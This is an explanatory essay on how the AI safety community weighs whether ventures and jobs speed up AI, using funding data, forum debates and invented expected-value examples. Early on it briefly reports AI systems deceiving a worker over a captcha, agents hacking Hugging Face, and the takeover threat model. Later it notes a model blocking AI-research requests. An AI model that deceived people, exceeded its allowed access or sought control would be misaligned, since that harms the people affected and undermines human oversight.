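# How the AI safety community judges whether its members' projects and jobs do good, and how profit can draw them into speeding up AI

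## The community and the choice its members face

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, charities and online forums whose members try to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and with the rationalists, a group interested in clear reasoning that began to worry about AI before almost anyone else. The community has no membership list and no one in charge, but its members read the same few websites and apply to the same few funders. Many of them know one another, and they hold strong views on where their friends work.

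Many people in the AI safety community work for, invest in or have founded companies that build the technology they fear. The most important of these are the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models.

### What members expect and fear

Most people in the community expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. To convey the scale, Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, asks the reader to imagine being a hunter-gatherer 15,000 years ago and hearing that humans would one day build cities of millions and fly through the air. Many now expect transformative AI soon. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a statement from Coefficient Giving, the community's largest funder, says it may arrive within the next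 few years, and cites the rise of coding agents and the frontier companies' revenue growth as reasons for the change of mind.

The most common fear is roughly that somebody will build a system that is very good at getting things done but whose goals do not quite match those of its operators. The system would behave well while people could still correct it, then eventually take control, because control over the world helps with almost any goal. *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) gives a small example of worrying conduct from early 2023, when an AI system that could not solve a captcha hired a human worker to do it. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the system replied that it had a vision impairment. In a larger example from July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days.

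Not everyone in the field believes the takeover story. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found seven who accepted it to some degree and two who explicitly disagreed. These are minimum counts, since not every interview covered every topic. Others worried more about extreme inequality, or about people gradually losing their say as institutions decay. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in the field, was available to interview, so the sample probably understates the field's fear of takeover.

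The interviewer also asked what mistakes the community had made. Some interviewees named its support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had contributed to a race. Some named its calls for a pause in AI development. There was no consensus, and people who disagree about these mistakes would understandably also disagree about who should take which job.

### Numbers, money and forums

The field is small but has grown quickly. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The 2025 figure is based on a count of roughly 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The count covers only staff at organisations that the counter could find, so it misses many academics.

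BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses with a staff of seven, provides a rough check on that figure. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of its former students work full-time in AI safety. Either the field has grown a good deal since the count or the count was too low, and probably both. The AI companies themselves have even fewer safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of company staffing to calculate that they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

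Two organisations that train newcomers expect about 2,000 people to complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, and another 300 to complete other kinds of fellowship. That total is about twice the size of the whole field as counted in 2025. Most of these people will soon have to decide whom to work for.

The money comes from a handful of sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, compares it with other funders. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses, and some money may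 appear in more than one row.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss non-profit, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
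| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors, none of them a major AI company or its staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |

(The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up two whole funds, one of which also pays for work on other global risks.)

On these estimates, the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026 (second row) will be a foundation whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's. 80,000 Hours also thinks it plausible that a stock-market listing of Anthropic would bring a surge of donations to the field. The people who would judge the frontier companies may therefore increasingly be paid with money that those companies made. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient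 Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

Most of the debate happens in public, on two websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a home for the rationalists. He had been writing warnings about machine intelligence since the early 2000s and had co-founded the institute that became MIRI. The EA Forum serves effective altruists in the same way. On both sites members post essays, readers vote them up or down, and founders, funders and their critics answer one another in the comments. Some people involved in these debates also help decide which projects get funded. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, announced a new grant-making scheme, Lightcone Commons.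 Manifund reports that the scheme is expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and that Yudkowsky is one of its fifteen evaluators.

### Capability work and safety work

Members sort work into two kinds. Capability work mainly makes AI systems more powerful, or brings powerful ones sooner. Safety work mainly aims to make a catastrophe less likely.

The same work can meet both definitions, because one depends on the work's effect and the other on its aim. The standard example is training a model from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI, several of them worried about catastrophe, developed the method from 2017 as a step towards getting more powerful systems to do what people want. It also helped turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial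 race in late 2022.

The simple rule "do safety work and avoid capability work" doesn't settle whether to work on human feedback, or on much else that makes a model more reliable, since customers will pay for reliability.

### The community's part in three companies

The whole debate stems from this community's role in the three leading frontier AI companies. Its people and money helped start or support all three, though its ties to some are stronger than to others.

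Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That summer, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Through it they met Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early. Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him of the danger from AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

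OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so his remark is somewhat weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. The community's financial tie to OpenAI is easier to document. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million over three years. As part of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and took on joint oversight of its safety and governance work.

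People still use the reasoning behind that grant to defend working with frontier companies. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. A seat inside OpenAI would let the funder press for safety research and serious thinking about policy. It would also connect the funder with leading researchers and make safety a more respectable thing for them to work on. By its own account, Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for the partnership, and the money was secondary. It planned to decide on renewal by asking whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing the risks, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

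Critics sometimes overstate this grant's role by saying that the community created OpenAI. OpenAI was already more than a year old by then and, as Open Philanthropy noted, had significant funding from elsewhere. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum thread, says it is a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the funder. The same thread includes a concession that it is hard to show what difference any one board member made, so it is also hard to prove that the board seat did much to make OpenAI safer.

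The tie to Anthropic is much closer. Seven people who had left OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded it in 2021. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had disclosed at the foot of its grant page that Dario was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million and announced in May 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. All three appear in the table of safety funders above, though not always under these names.

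Anthropic's founders and much of its first money came from inside the community, while DeepMind and OpenAI drew on it for introductions, early investment and some of their motivation. The community therefore helped create these frontier companies, though this doesn't settle whether they would have appeared anyway or whether the world is worse for having them. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work in AI safety, acknowledges that some people think the field's impact so far has been mostly negative, partly because it drew attention to how much money AI could make.

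### Two questions

A member of the community who has an idea for a company, or an offer from one, has to decide whether to go ahead. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a LessWrong thread from 2025, came from someone who had gone back and forth on this for three years while working on Coordinal Research, a venture to automate safety research. The advice they got gave them "constant whiplash". People who build tests for dangerous abilities hear that they are just doing the AI companies' work for them, and people who want to automate safety research hear that they are really doing capability work. Sometimes the same adviser gives the opposite opinion a month later. A would-be founder can play safe by staying in research or a non-profit, build something harmless that has little to do with the main dangers, or follow a gut feeling and start the controversial company.

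Jobs raise the same difficulty for far more people, since few members will ever found anything.

The community also has to work out what it should expect of its members and how it can uphold that. It has no legal power over anybody, but it can advise people, praise or criticise them, fund them or decline to, and stop inviting them to events. For years it could leave the matter vague, but that became harder in April 2025, when three researchers from Epoch AI, a forecasting group that Coefficient Giving had been funding, founded Mechanize, a company with the stated goal of automating all work.

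The LessWrong thread was a response to that news, and the replies show how little the community had agreed on beforehand. One commenter objected to any culture in which everything a member does has to be good for AI safety specifically, since most companies do good by making things that people want. Another answered that the question was what guidelines should apply to start-ups that set out to help with AI safety, not to companies in general.

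## What standard a project should meet, and why a few ventures matter most

Those two commenters partly had different questions in mind. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who objected, took "net positive" in its ordinary sense, that the world is better off with the start-up than without it. The commenter who answered him and the founder who had opened the thread wanted to know about start-ups that set out to make a catastrophe less likely. When the founder explained this, Habryka agreed that it was a very different question.

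### Two standards

To meet the easier standard, a venture must do more expected good than harm. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Habryka guesses that almost any technology start-up can meet it if reasonable people run the company and it doesn't speed up AI. Any benefit then counts in its favour. To meet the harder standard, a venture must help substantially with AI safety. A company that makes invoicing software meets only the easier standard, but nobody minds because it never set out to help with AI safety.

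The founder seems to have received conflicting advice largely because advisers used different standards without saying which. People who study jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) heard that someone would solve the problem anyway and that it wasn't the core of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Those objections imply that the work is useless, but useless work can still be harmless. Advisers were objecting to harm when they described the automation of safety research as capability work, or warned that money would pull the founders towards the frontier whatever they promised. Companies that test for dangerous abilities heard both kinds of objection, that their tests wouldn't work on a superintelligence and that in the meantime the tests would give AI companies an undeserved reputation for caution.

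One adviser could believe all of this without contradiction. That doesn't explain why some advisers reversed themselves within a month. They were probably unsure.

A venture can do good for AI safety and still fail the easier standard. The founder asked about a start-up that brings transformative AI slightly closer but solves core problems of controlling it. The answer depends on how much closer it brings AI and how much of the control problem it solves, and nobody in the thread estimated either. Training from human feedback is a real example, and people still disagree about it. Even a founder who aims at AI safety therefore has to check for harm and meet both standards.

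The most popular suggestion in the thread was anything that improves interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The commenter called this an obvious good, as long as it provably improves people's understanding and doesn't just make them think they understand. A tool that gave false confidence could lead a company to release a system it should have held back.

Another commenter offered some quick thoughts on where particular companies fall:

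| Kind of company | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Works on interpretability, alignment, testing or security | Goodfire, Gray Swan, Conjecture, Deep Eval | Net positive |
| Applies AI to one problem without making AI more capable in general | Midjourney, Suno, Replit, Cursor | Neutral or debatable |
| Keeps up with the frontier, with a strong safety culture and heavy spending on alignment | Anthropic | Neutral or debatable |
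| Means to build general AI without a significant commitment to safety | Keen Technologies | Net negative |
| Speeds AI up or worsens the race, with nothing to make up for it | None given | Net negative |

Anthropic and Suno get the same verdict here for very different reasons. Suno makes songs and probably has a tiny effect on the risk of catastrophe, while Anthropic could raise or lower that risk enormously. Someone with time to think hard about only one of them should choose Anthropic.

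### Why Habryka would leave most ventures alone

Habryka thinks almost all start-ups are really great. He believes a very small set end up harming the world, usually because they make a leveraged bet on creating very powerful AI or on using AI to speed up AI research. Such a bet is leveraged because a small team can have a huge effect if it succeeds. He therefore objected to judging everything members do by whether it helps with AI safety.

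The economics behind his optimism is fairly standard. *Towards effective entrepreneurship*, an EA Forum post on what makes a start-up valuable, begins with the customers, who give up money and time for a product. People usually buy things that improve their lives, so a company with willing customers is probably doing them some good. This reasoning can fail in two ways. Some products, such as cigarettes and addictive games, harm the people who buy them. And some companies affect people who took no part in the sale. These side effects can be bad, or they can be good, as when a company sells clean energy to households that would otherwise burn kerosene.

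Some effective altruists are less optimistic about ordinary business because they think people buy many things mainly to show off. But the second exception matters more for AI. A company that builds a dangerously powerful system may delight its customers, while billions of people who bought nothing share the risk. So although healthy sales are decent evidence that invoicing software does good, they are almost no evidence that a venture in very powerful AI does, since the price doesn't reflect the interests of everyone it could harm.

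Habryka went through some examples. Elicit makes an AI research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. He didn't think it was making the world much worse, though he found it hard to say whether its overall effect was good or bad. He had three tests:

- whether the company brings powerful AI much closer;
- whether it makes the eventual take-off sharper, so that AI goes from useful to overwhelming in less time and people have less chance to react;
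- whether it uses up the political goodwill that governments and companies would need in order to cooperate.

He didn't feel that Elicit was doing much of any of these. The tests are useful because a company could pass the first and fail another. For example, a firm that lobbied hard against all regulation might use up a lot of goodwill without making any model more capable.

Habryka was more positive about Midjourney, which generates images, and Suno, which generates music. He thought that both, and basically all the other AI art start-ups, were good for the world. Suno had let the LessWrong team make an album that he thought improved rationalist culture, and Midjourney had helped them improve the site. It is a bit of a stretch to count these as contributions to AI safety, and his argument didn't depend on them. He said such companies mostly make the world better in the way that most companies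 in history have.

Others would dispute this on copyright grounds. Artists have sued Midjourney and record companies have sued Suno for training on their work, and they too are third parties to the sale. But courts and customers already know how to deal with this sort of harm, and AI safety people have no special expertise in copyright.

He thought art companies might harm AI safety only by drawing investment into the AI sector if they succeeded, though this might be enough to make them harmful overall. He still thought that when members give advice or set norms, they should treat this kind of work as something that could definitely be good.

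### Why this community would produce the exceptions

If harmful ventures were spread evenly across the population, a few thousand people who worry about AI would found hardly any of them. Habryka thinks that they found a surprising number, and he has an explanation:

1. To make unusually large profits, a founder generally has to know or believe something that competitors don't. Once everyone agrees that an idea is good, rivals crowd in until there is little profit left. Investors call the extra return "alpha", and Habryka uses the same word.
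2. What sets this community apart from the rest of the world is that its members expect very powerful AI, and expect AI to speed up AI research.
3. A member who wants to make as much money as possible, and who asks what they know that others don't, will therefore tend to end up with one of those two technologies.
4. Those are the same two technologies that lie behind most of the harmful ventures.

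Nobody in this story has to be reckless. A founder only has to be ambitious and right about the future.

The community also has the unusual belief that powerful AI may be catastrophic, but it's harder to build a profitable safety company on that fear than to build a company on a forecast. Customers can see that a more capable model works, so they don't need any view about the future to buy it, but they have to share the seller's worry before they will buy protection from a rogue superintelligence. One commenter asked who would buy from a safety start-up and why, given that the big AI companies have more money and better tools and still don't seem to put much effort into the problem.

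The history of the three leading frontier companies fits Habryka's argument less well than one might expect. OpenAI started as a non-profit. Anthropic's founders left a company that already had plenty of commercial promise, and said they wanted to put safety first. Profit may have changed these organisations later, but it isn't an obvious reason for their founding. Strictly, the argument covers only community members who are trying to make money.

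A slightly broader explanation than profit seems to fit better. Someone who thinks one technology will decide the future will want to be near it, whether for money, for influence or to make it safe. All three motives lead to the same few kinds of company, and the wish to make the technology safe probably draws the most people from a community like AI safety. That motive also makes risky ventures harder for advisers to identify, since they can't find them by looking for greedy founders.

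### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers to illustrate the argument, that members of the community start 200 ventures. Of these, 195 are ordinary and do 1 unit of good each, for a total of 195. The other five are bets on powerful AI, each with a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Each bet has an expected harm of 100 units, so the five together have an expected harm of 500. The expected total for all 200 ventures is 195 − 500 = −305.

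So the community as a whole does harm even though 97.5% of the ventures do good. The median venture is worth +1, but the average is about −1.5.

Even two bad bets in 200, instead of five, would be enough to cancel out everything else. With one bet the total would be 199 − 100 = +99, and with two it would be 198 − 200 = −2.

Suppose the community has reviewers who can look closely at ventures and give good advice. If they made each of the 195 ordinary ventures 50% better, they would add 97.5 units. If they persuaded just one of the five founders to start an ordinary company instead, they would add 101. This is the case for scrutinizing a few members closely and leaving most alone.

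The next step is to compare the community with everyone else. Suppose that one outside founder in a thousand makes a bet of this kind, while members do so 25 times as often because of what they believe:

| 200 founders drawn from | Share who bet on powerful AI | Expected number of bets | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general population | 0.1% | 0.2 | +179.8 |
| The community | 2.5% | 5 | −305 |

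Two hundred outsiders do a good deal of good in total and need no supervision. Two hundred members of the AI safety community do harm in total because of a few of them, even though the rest behave exactly like the outsiders. General advice such as "start-ups are good, go and found one" could then be right for the public but wrong for people worried about AI.

The example also shows why a good track record proves little. If the five bets are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of them goes wrong. All 200 ventures would then have turned out useful or at worst harmless, and the people who objected to five of them would look foolish even if they were right about the odds.

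The result depends on three figures that the made-up example assumes: how much harm a bet could do, how likely that harm is, and how much of it would have happened without the founder. If each bet had only a 3% chance of disaster, the total would be 195 − 150 = +45. The break-even point is 3.9%, and nobody can measure such probabilities precisely enough to tell 3% from 5%. Despite this uncertainty, the five bets determine whether the total is positive or negative.

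### Whether the large effects could be good

In the example, a bet on powerful AI either goes badly or does nothing. But many people who make such bets, including some at Anthropic, think their bets could do an enormous amount of good. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, describes dozens of people at Anthropic who make AI more capable because they think it is net positive to have Anthropic at the frontier, but who wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

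They reason, much as supporters of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did, that if somebody is going to build the most capable models anyway, it should be somebody worried about catastrophe. On this view, Anthropic's founding was one of the rare large successes.

Samin flatly rejects this. In his view, Anthropic's part in the race brings catastrophe closer and makes it more likely. He doesn't object strongly to people doing alignment research there, but he thinks no one should help the company make its models more capable.

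The invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose each of the five bets has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and also some chance of doing 1,000 units of good. If the chance of good is also 10%, the bets cancel out and the 200 ventures together are worth +195. If it is 15%, they are worth +445. If it is 5%, they are worth −55. Changing either probability by a few percentage points affects the total more than all the ordinary ventures do.

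Habryka's advice about where to look therefore holds up under this objection, but his claim that the few ventures that matter most are harmful needs its own argument. People who agree with him usually argue that human extinction is permanent, while most of the benefits of powerful AI would still be available if it came ten years later. The usual reply is that delay would also lead to deaths, since people die every day of diseases that better AI might help to cure. A more specific reply is that Anthropic hardly changes the timing, because others would build the same systems anyway. That reply depends on how much a company speeds AI up, which people have to estimate and can't settle by arguing about motives.

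There is also reason to distrust founders' own estimates. If many people consider the same risky venture and any one of them can go ahead alone, the person who does so will tend to be whoever most overrates it (philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse). Founders who sincerely put their chance of doing great good at 15% rather than 5% are therefore likely, as a group, to be more optimistic than the evidence supports. Critics can overrate the danger, but that mistake doesn't usually create anything new.

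### The typical venture and the money it attracts

One commenter in the thread went much further than Habryka. As far as this person could tell, every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had been net negative, and such people were starting too many companies. The commenter allowed that good ideas for AI start-ups might exist, but was confident that the median idea that somebody thinks is net positive is actually net negative.

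This claim is about the typical venture, while Habryka's is about the exceptions. If the typical idea is harmful, founders should presume that theirs is too and require strong evidence before going ahead, but if only a few ideas are harmful, founders can go ahead once they have checked that theirs isn't one of them.

The commenter soon took back most of the claim, writing that they should have said every generalist frontier AI company had been net negative. They thought narrow companies that provide useful services and have practically no chance of speeding up general AI were probably net positive. The founder of Coordinal had been about to mention Haize Labs and Gray Swan, which both seemed to be doing great work on making models harder to jailbreak.

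After this correction, the commenter and Habryka more or less agree. The narrower claim is also based on very few cases, since safety-conscious people have founded only a handful of general frontier companies. These companies share many people and ideas (Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI), so even if all of them did harm, that would be more like one or two pieces of evidence than five or six.

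The founder had often heard a separate argument that any AI start-up is bad, because it increases investment in AI and so brings powerful AI closer. If that is right, ordinary AI companies are a problem after all. Suppose that all 195 ordinary ventures in the invented example are AI companies, and that each does 1 unit of good for its customers but 2 units of harm by attracting money to the field. Their total is then −195. The five bets still do more harm than all the others combined, but the 195 would now be too harmful to ignore.

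A small start-up probably adds little to total investment in AI. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026), AI companies took in about $202 billion of venture funding in 2025, close to half of the world total. A start-up that raises $2 million receives about one part in 100,000 of that. Most of the $2 million would probably have gone to another AI company anyway, since the investors were already looking for one.

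A small company could matter more by example than by the money it raises. If an AI music app makes its backers rich, other investors will look for similar companies. But this influence is very uneven. ChatGPT persuaded far more people to invest in AI than the hundreds of forgettable apps that followed it. So the investment argument is mostly another reason to look at a few very successful companies. It also suggests continuing to watch ordinary ventures, because one of them can become very successful.

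This has already happened to Cursor, which makes a tool for writing code with AI. The commenter's table lists it with the art companies, as a business that applies AI to a specific problem without making AI more capable in general. *Investing in Mirendil* (Bornstein and Aubakirova, 2026) reports that Cursor began by relying on other companies' models, then built its own on top of freely available ones, and by June 2026 was training frontier models from scratch at SpaceX. Bornstein and Aubakirova, who are investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, present this as a success story. Someone who checked Cursor only once, in early 2025, would have missed the change.

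Another commenter suggested that, if the danger comes from a few gigantic successes, a start-up could limit its incentive to become one in advance by selling someone an option to buy the whole company for a billion dollars. If the company later became worth ten billion, the option holder would buy it for one billion and keep the difference, so the founders would gain nothing from growing it past the first billion.

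Someone objected that OpenAI had tried this by capping investors' profits, and that it hadn't worked. The proposer answered that OpenAI had done the opposite, because its investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. With a limit that high, the proposer argued, investors still want the company to pursue strategies that would return far more than 100 times if successful.

One problem with the option is that its holder would want the company to become as valuable as possible, and might have bought it for that reason. Another, which a further commenter more or less pointed out, is that a company's value is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A small research team could publish a discovery that speeds up the whole field without ever being worth a billion dollars. The same commenter thought that, ideally, a start-up would be worth billions if and only if someone had solved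 AI safety, but nobody suggested how to write that into a contract.

### Ordinary investors now share the belief

Habryka's explanation depends on the community believing something that most people don't. That difference in belief clearly existed in 2010, when DeepMind was looking for its first investors and few people with money took general AI seriously. It was much smaller by 2025, and most of what remained has disappeared in 2026.

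The clearest sign is a company called Mirendil. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025. The Next Web reported that six months later they announced a first funding round of $200 million, which valued their company at $1 billion although it had no product. Mirendil wants to build AI that does the work of an AI researcher. It would design experiments, search for good settings, evaluate the resulting models and run the next round of training. This plan matches one of Habryka's two examples of a harmful bet almost word for word.

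Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led the round, and Nvidia also invested. All three are very mainstream technology investors, and their reasons had little to do with the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bornstein and Aubakirova argue that AI has too many uses for a handful of companies to handle, and that engineers elsewhere need tools to build their own models. The big AI companies have mostly built such tools for themselves but have little reason to offer them to competitors, so Bornstein and Aubakirova think an independent company should.

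According to the same post, one of Anthropic's recent models, Fable 5, blocked requests for help with advanced AI research, as well as requests involving safety risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The investors see a gap in the market where people who fear self-improving AI see a sensible precaution. Mirendil's founders don't share the fear either. According to The Next Web, they call self-improving AI the "shortest path" to faster science and think people can supervise it and needn't avoid it.

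On November 12, 2026, Mirendil (2026) announced that it had raised another $1 billion from investors including Google. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the round valued the company at $5 billion, five times its June valuation.

By then, one Mirendil researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computing costs. Agents produced over 99% of the code, carried out the experiments and worked out why some of them failed. The researcher's part was to pick the ideas and judge whether the results were reliable. In Mirendil's own comparison of five models, this one came second on average at predicting code. This means one person can now do a job that used to take a team, though it is still a long way from AI that improves itself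 without help.

Recursive Superintelligence is a similar case to Mirendil. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported that the company raised that amount at a valuation of $4.65 billion before it had published any concrete technical results. The company's announcement described AI that improves itself as the fastest path to superintelligence. One of the lead investors was GV, Google's venture capital arm. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* explains the idea as "AI is code, and now AI can code," which a LessWrong post might have said ten years ago.

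Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives rough totals for investment in self-improving AI of more than $3 billion in six months and more than $5 billion since January. The recipients include start-ups by David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist at Google DeepMind. A Shanghai state fund has backed several Chinese start-ups. None of these companies had yet achieved the full loop, in which each AI builds a better one. The frontier companies OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, according to Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026).

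All this weakens step two of Habryka's explanation. A member who wants to get rich can no longer count on being early to the idea that AI will do AI research, because Google's venture arm has had the same idea. Only the community's fear of the result is still unusual, and that fear is mainly a reason not to build AI that does AI research.

Members won't necessarily found fewer such companies. They may have lost the advantage of an unusual belief, but some have experience that investors now pay a great deal for. Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research, at times working alone. Whatever Mehta and Neyshabur think of the AI safety community, they learned part of their trade at a company it helped to create. A critic could reasonably count Mirendil among the harms the community has contributed to. A defender could answer that several of the other start-ups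 came out of Google and Meta, so investors would have found someone else to fund.

In the invented example, suppose there are 10,000 outsiders besides the community's 200 founders. When one outsider in a thousand bet on powerful AI, outsiders made ten such bets and the community made five, a third of the total. If one outsider in a hundred now makes such a bet, outsiders make a hundred, and the community's five are less than a twentieth of the total.

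If each bet adds its own separate risk, the community's five are as harmful as before, so its members have just as much reason to avoid them. But if all 105 companies are racing towards the same discovery, removing five may delay it very little.

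## Estimating how much a project speeds AI up

Whether it matters that five of those 105 companies exist depends on how much each one adds. Members who try to estimate this mostly multiply a few rough guesses together. The guesses are often poor, but writing them down lets people see which one they disagree about.

### The calculation

For one person's work over one year, the steps are:

1. Take the share of the year's AI progress that an average person in the field contributes.
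2. Multiply it by how productive this person is compared with the average.
3. Multiply by the part of the work that nobody else would have done. The result is the acceleration, the time by which the work brings transformative AI forward.
4. Multiply by the harm of losing a day in which people could have prepared.
5. Subtract the harm that the work prevents by making AI safer.

If anything is left over, the work makes a catastrophe more likely.

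*Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours' collection of experts' views on jobs that advance AI, quotes an adviser who compared one researcher with the roughly 6,000 people who had papers at the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A year has 8,760 hours, so an average author brings AI forward by about an hour and a half. Someone 100 times as productive brings it forward by about six days. If 90% of that person's work would have happened anyway, they bring it forward by only about 15 hours.

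Whether losing 15 hours is negligible depends on step 4. Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points (a made-up figure, but not an unusual one in this community). Losing 15 hours then raises the chance by about 1 in 30,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is an expected 270,000 deaths. A very productive researcher who accepts these numbers therefore needs a safety benefit at least that large to justify the work.

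### A newer denominator

The count of 6,000 authors is five years old, and the field has grown a lot since then. If there are now 12,000 authors, which is only a guess, the average author's contribution falls to 44 minutes and the star's falls from 15 hours to about seven.

Conference authors may also be the wrong people to count. Much of the work that advances the frontier now happens inside a few companies, and many conference papers have no effect on it. If 3,000 people make nearly all the progress that matters, each of them accounts for almost three hours of each year's progress, four times the estimate based on conference authors. Both estimates slightly overstate the effect of adding a person, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so one more usually adds less than the average.

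By 2026, anyone making these estimates also has to decide how to count the AI systems that do research. If they contribute as much as all the human researchers together and work separately from them, each person's share halves. If they mainly multiply people's output, the shares stay the same on average but become more unequal, as Mirendil's one-person coding model suggests. The "100 times as productive" figure in the adviser's calculation may have been too high in 2021, but it is more plausible now.

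### Whether someone else would have done it

The 90% in the calculation is a guess about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. The result is very sensitive to this guess. With the adviser's other numbers unchanged, the estimated speedup is three days if replaceability is 50% and an hour and a half if it is 99%.

People who want a job at a frontier company have an obvious reason to choose a high figure, but they also have a decent argument for it, since these companies turn away many applicants. One adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours adds that the incentives to do capability work far outweigh anything a few worried individuals could contribute.

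80,000 Hours' guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024) recommends not relying much on the argument that someone else would otherwise do the job. Hiring is imperfect, but a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, hiring them may therefore do more harm than hiring that candidate would. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, in which case a new recruit adds to the work done instead of just replacing someone.

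Suppose someone turns down a job at an AI company, and the next candidate would have done 80% as much. If the company has exactly one vacancy, it loses only 20% of the first person's work. If it would have hired both candidates, it loses all of it. If the first person takes the job instead, the displaced candidate may go to a rival and displace someone there, so the field as a whole can end up with an extra person even if the company had only one vacancy.

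The guide concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. It also argues that people who believe a piece of work is harmful have a strong common-sense moral reason not to do it themselves, even if they estimate that it will happen without them.

Someone else would eventually have found almost any useful method, so how much a discovery speeds AI up depends on how much later they would have found it and whether other work was waiting for it. A method that arrives a year early brings transformative AI forward by far less than a year if researchers could have made progress on other things in the meantime.

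### Why founders need a different sum

The adviser's calculation treats a researcher as one worker among thousands who adds a little to an otherwise fixed total, but a founder can also change the rest of that total.

One way is to supply every frontier company. Suppose a ten-person start-up sells them all RL environments, which are simulated, automatically graded tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. (Mechanize sells such environments.) If its products raise the pace of the whole field by 5%, they bring AI forward by 18 days a year, as much as 300 of the adviser's average authors. Even if rival suppliers would have provided 90% of that speedup, the start-up still brings AI forward by almost two days a year. An employee of one frontier company can't easily speed up the whole field this way, because the company has a strong incentive to keep a good method from its competitors.

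A founder can also speed AI up by opening a new line of investment. Few start-ups do this, but a founder with a 1% chance of bringing AI forward by eight weeks this way speeds it up by about 13 hours in expectation.

Dividing by the number of researchers can't capture either effect. For a founder, steps 1 and 2 have to be replaced by a direct guess at how much the whole field would speed up if the company succeeded, multiplied by the chance that it does.

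### Which work speeds AI up most

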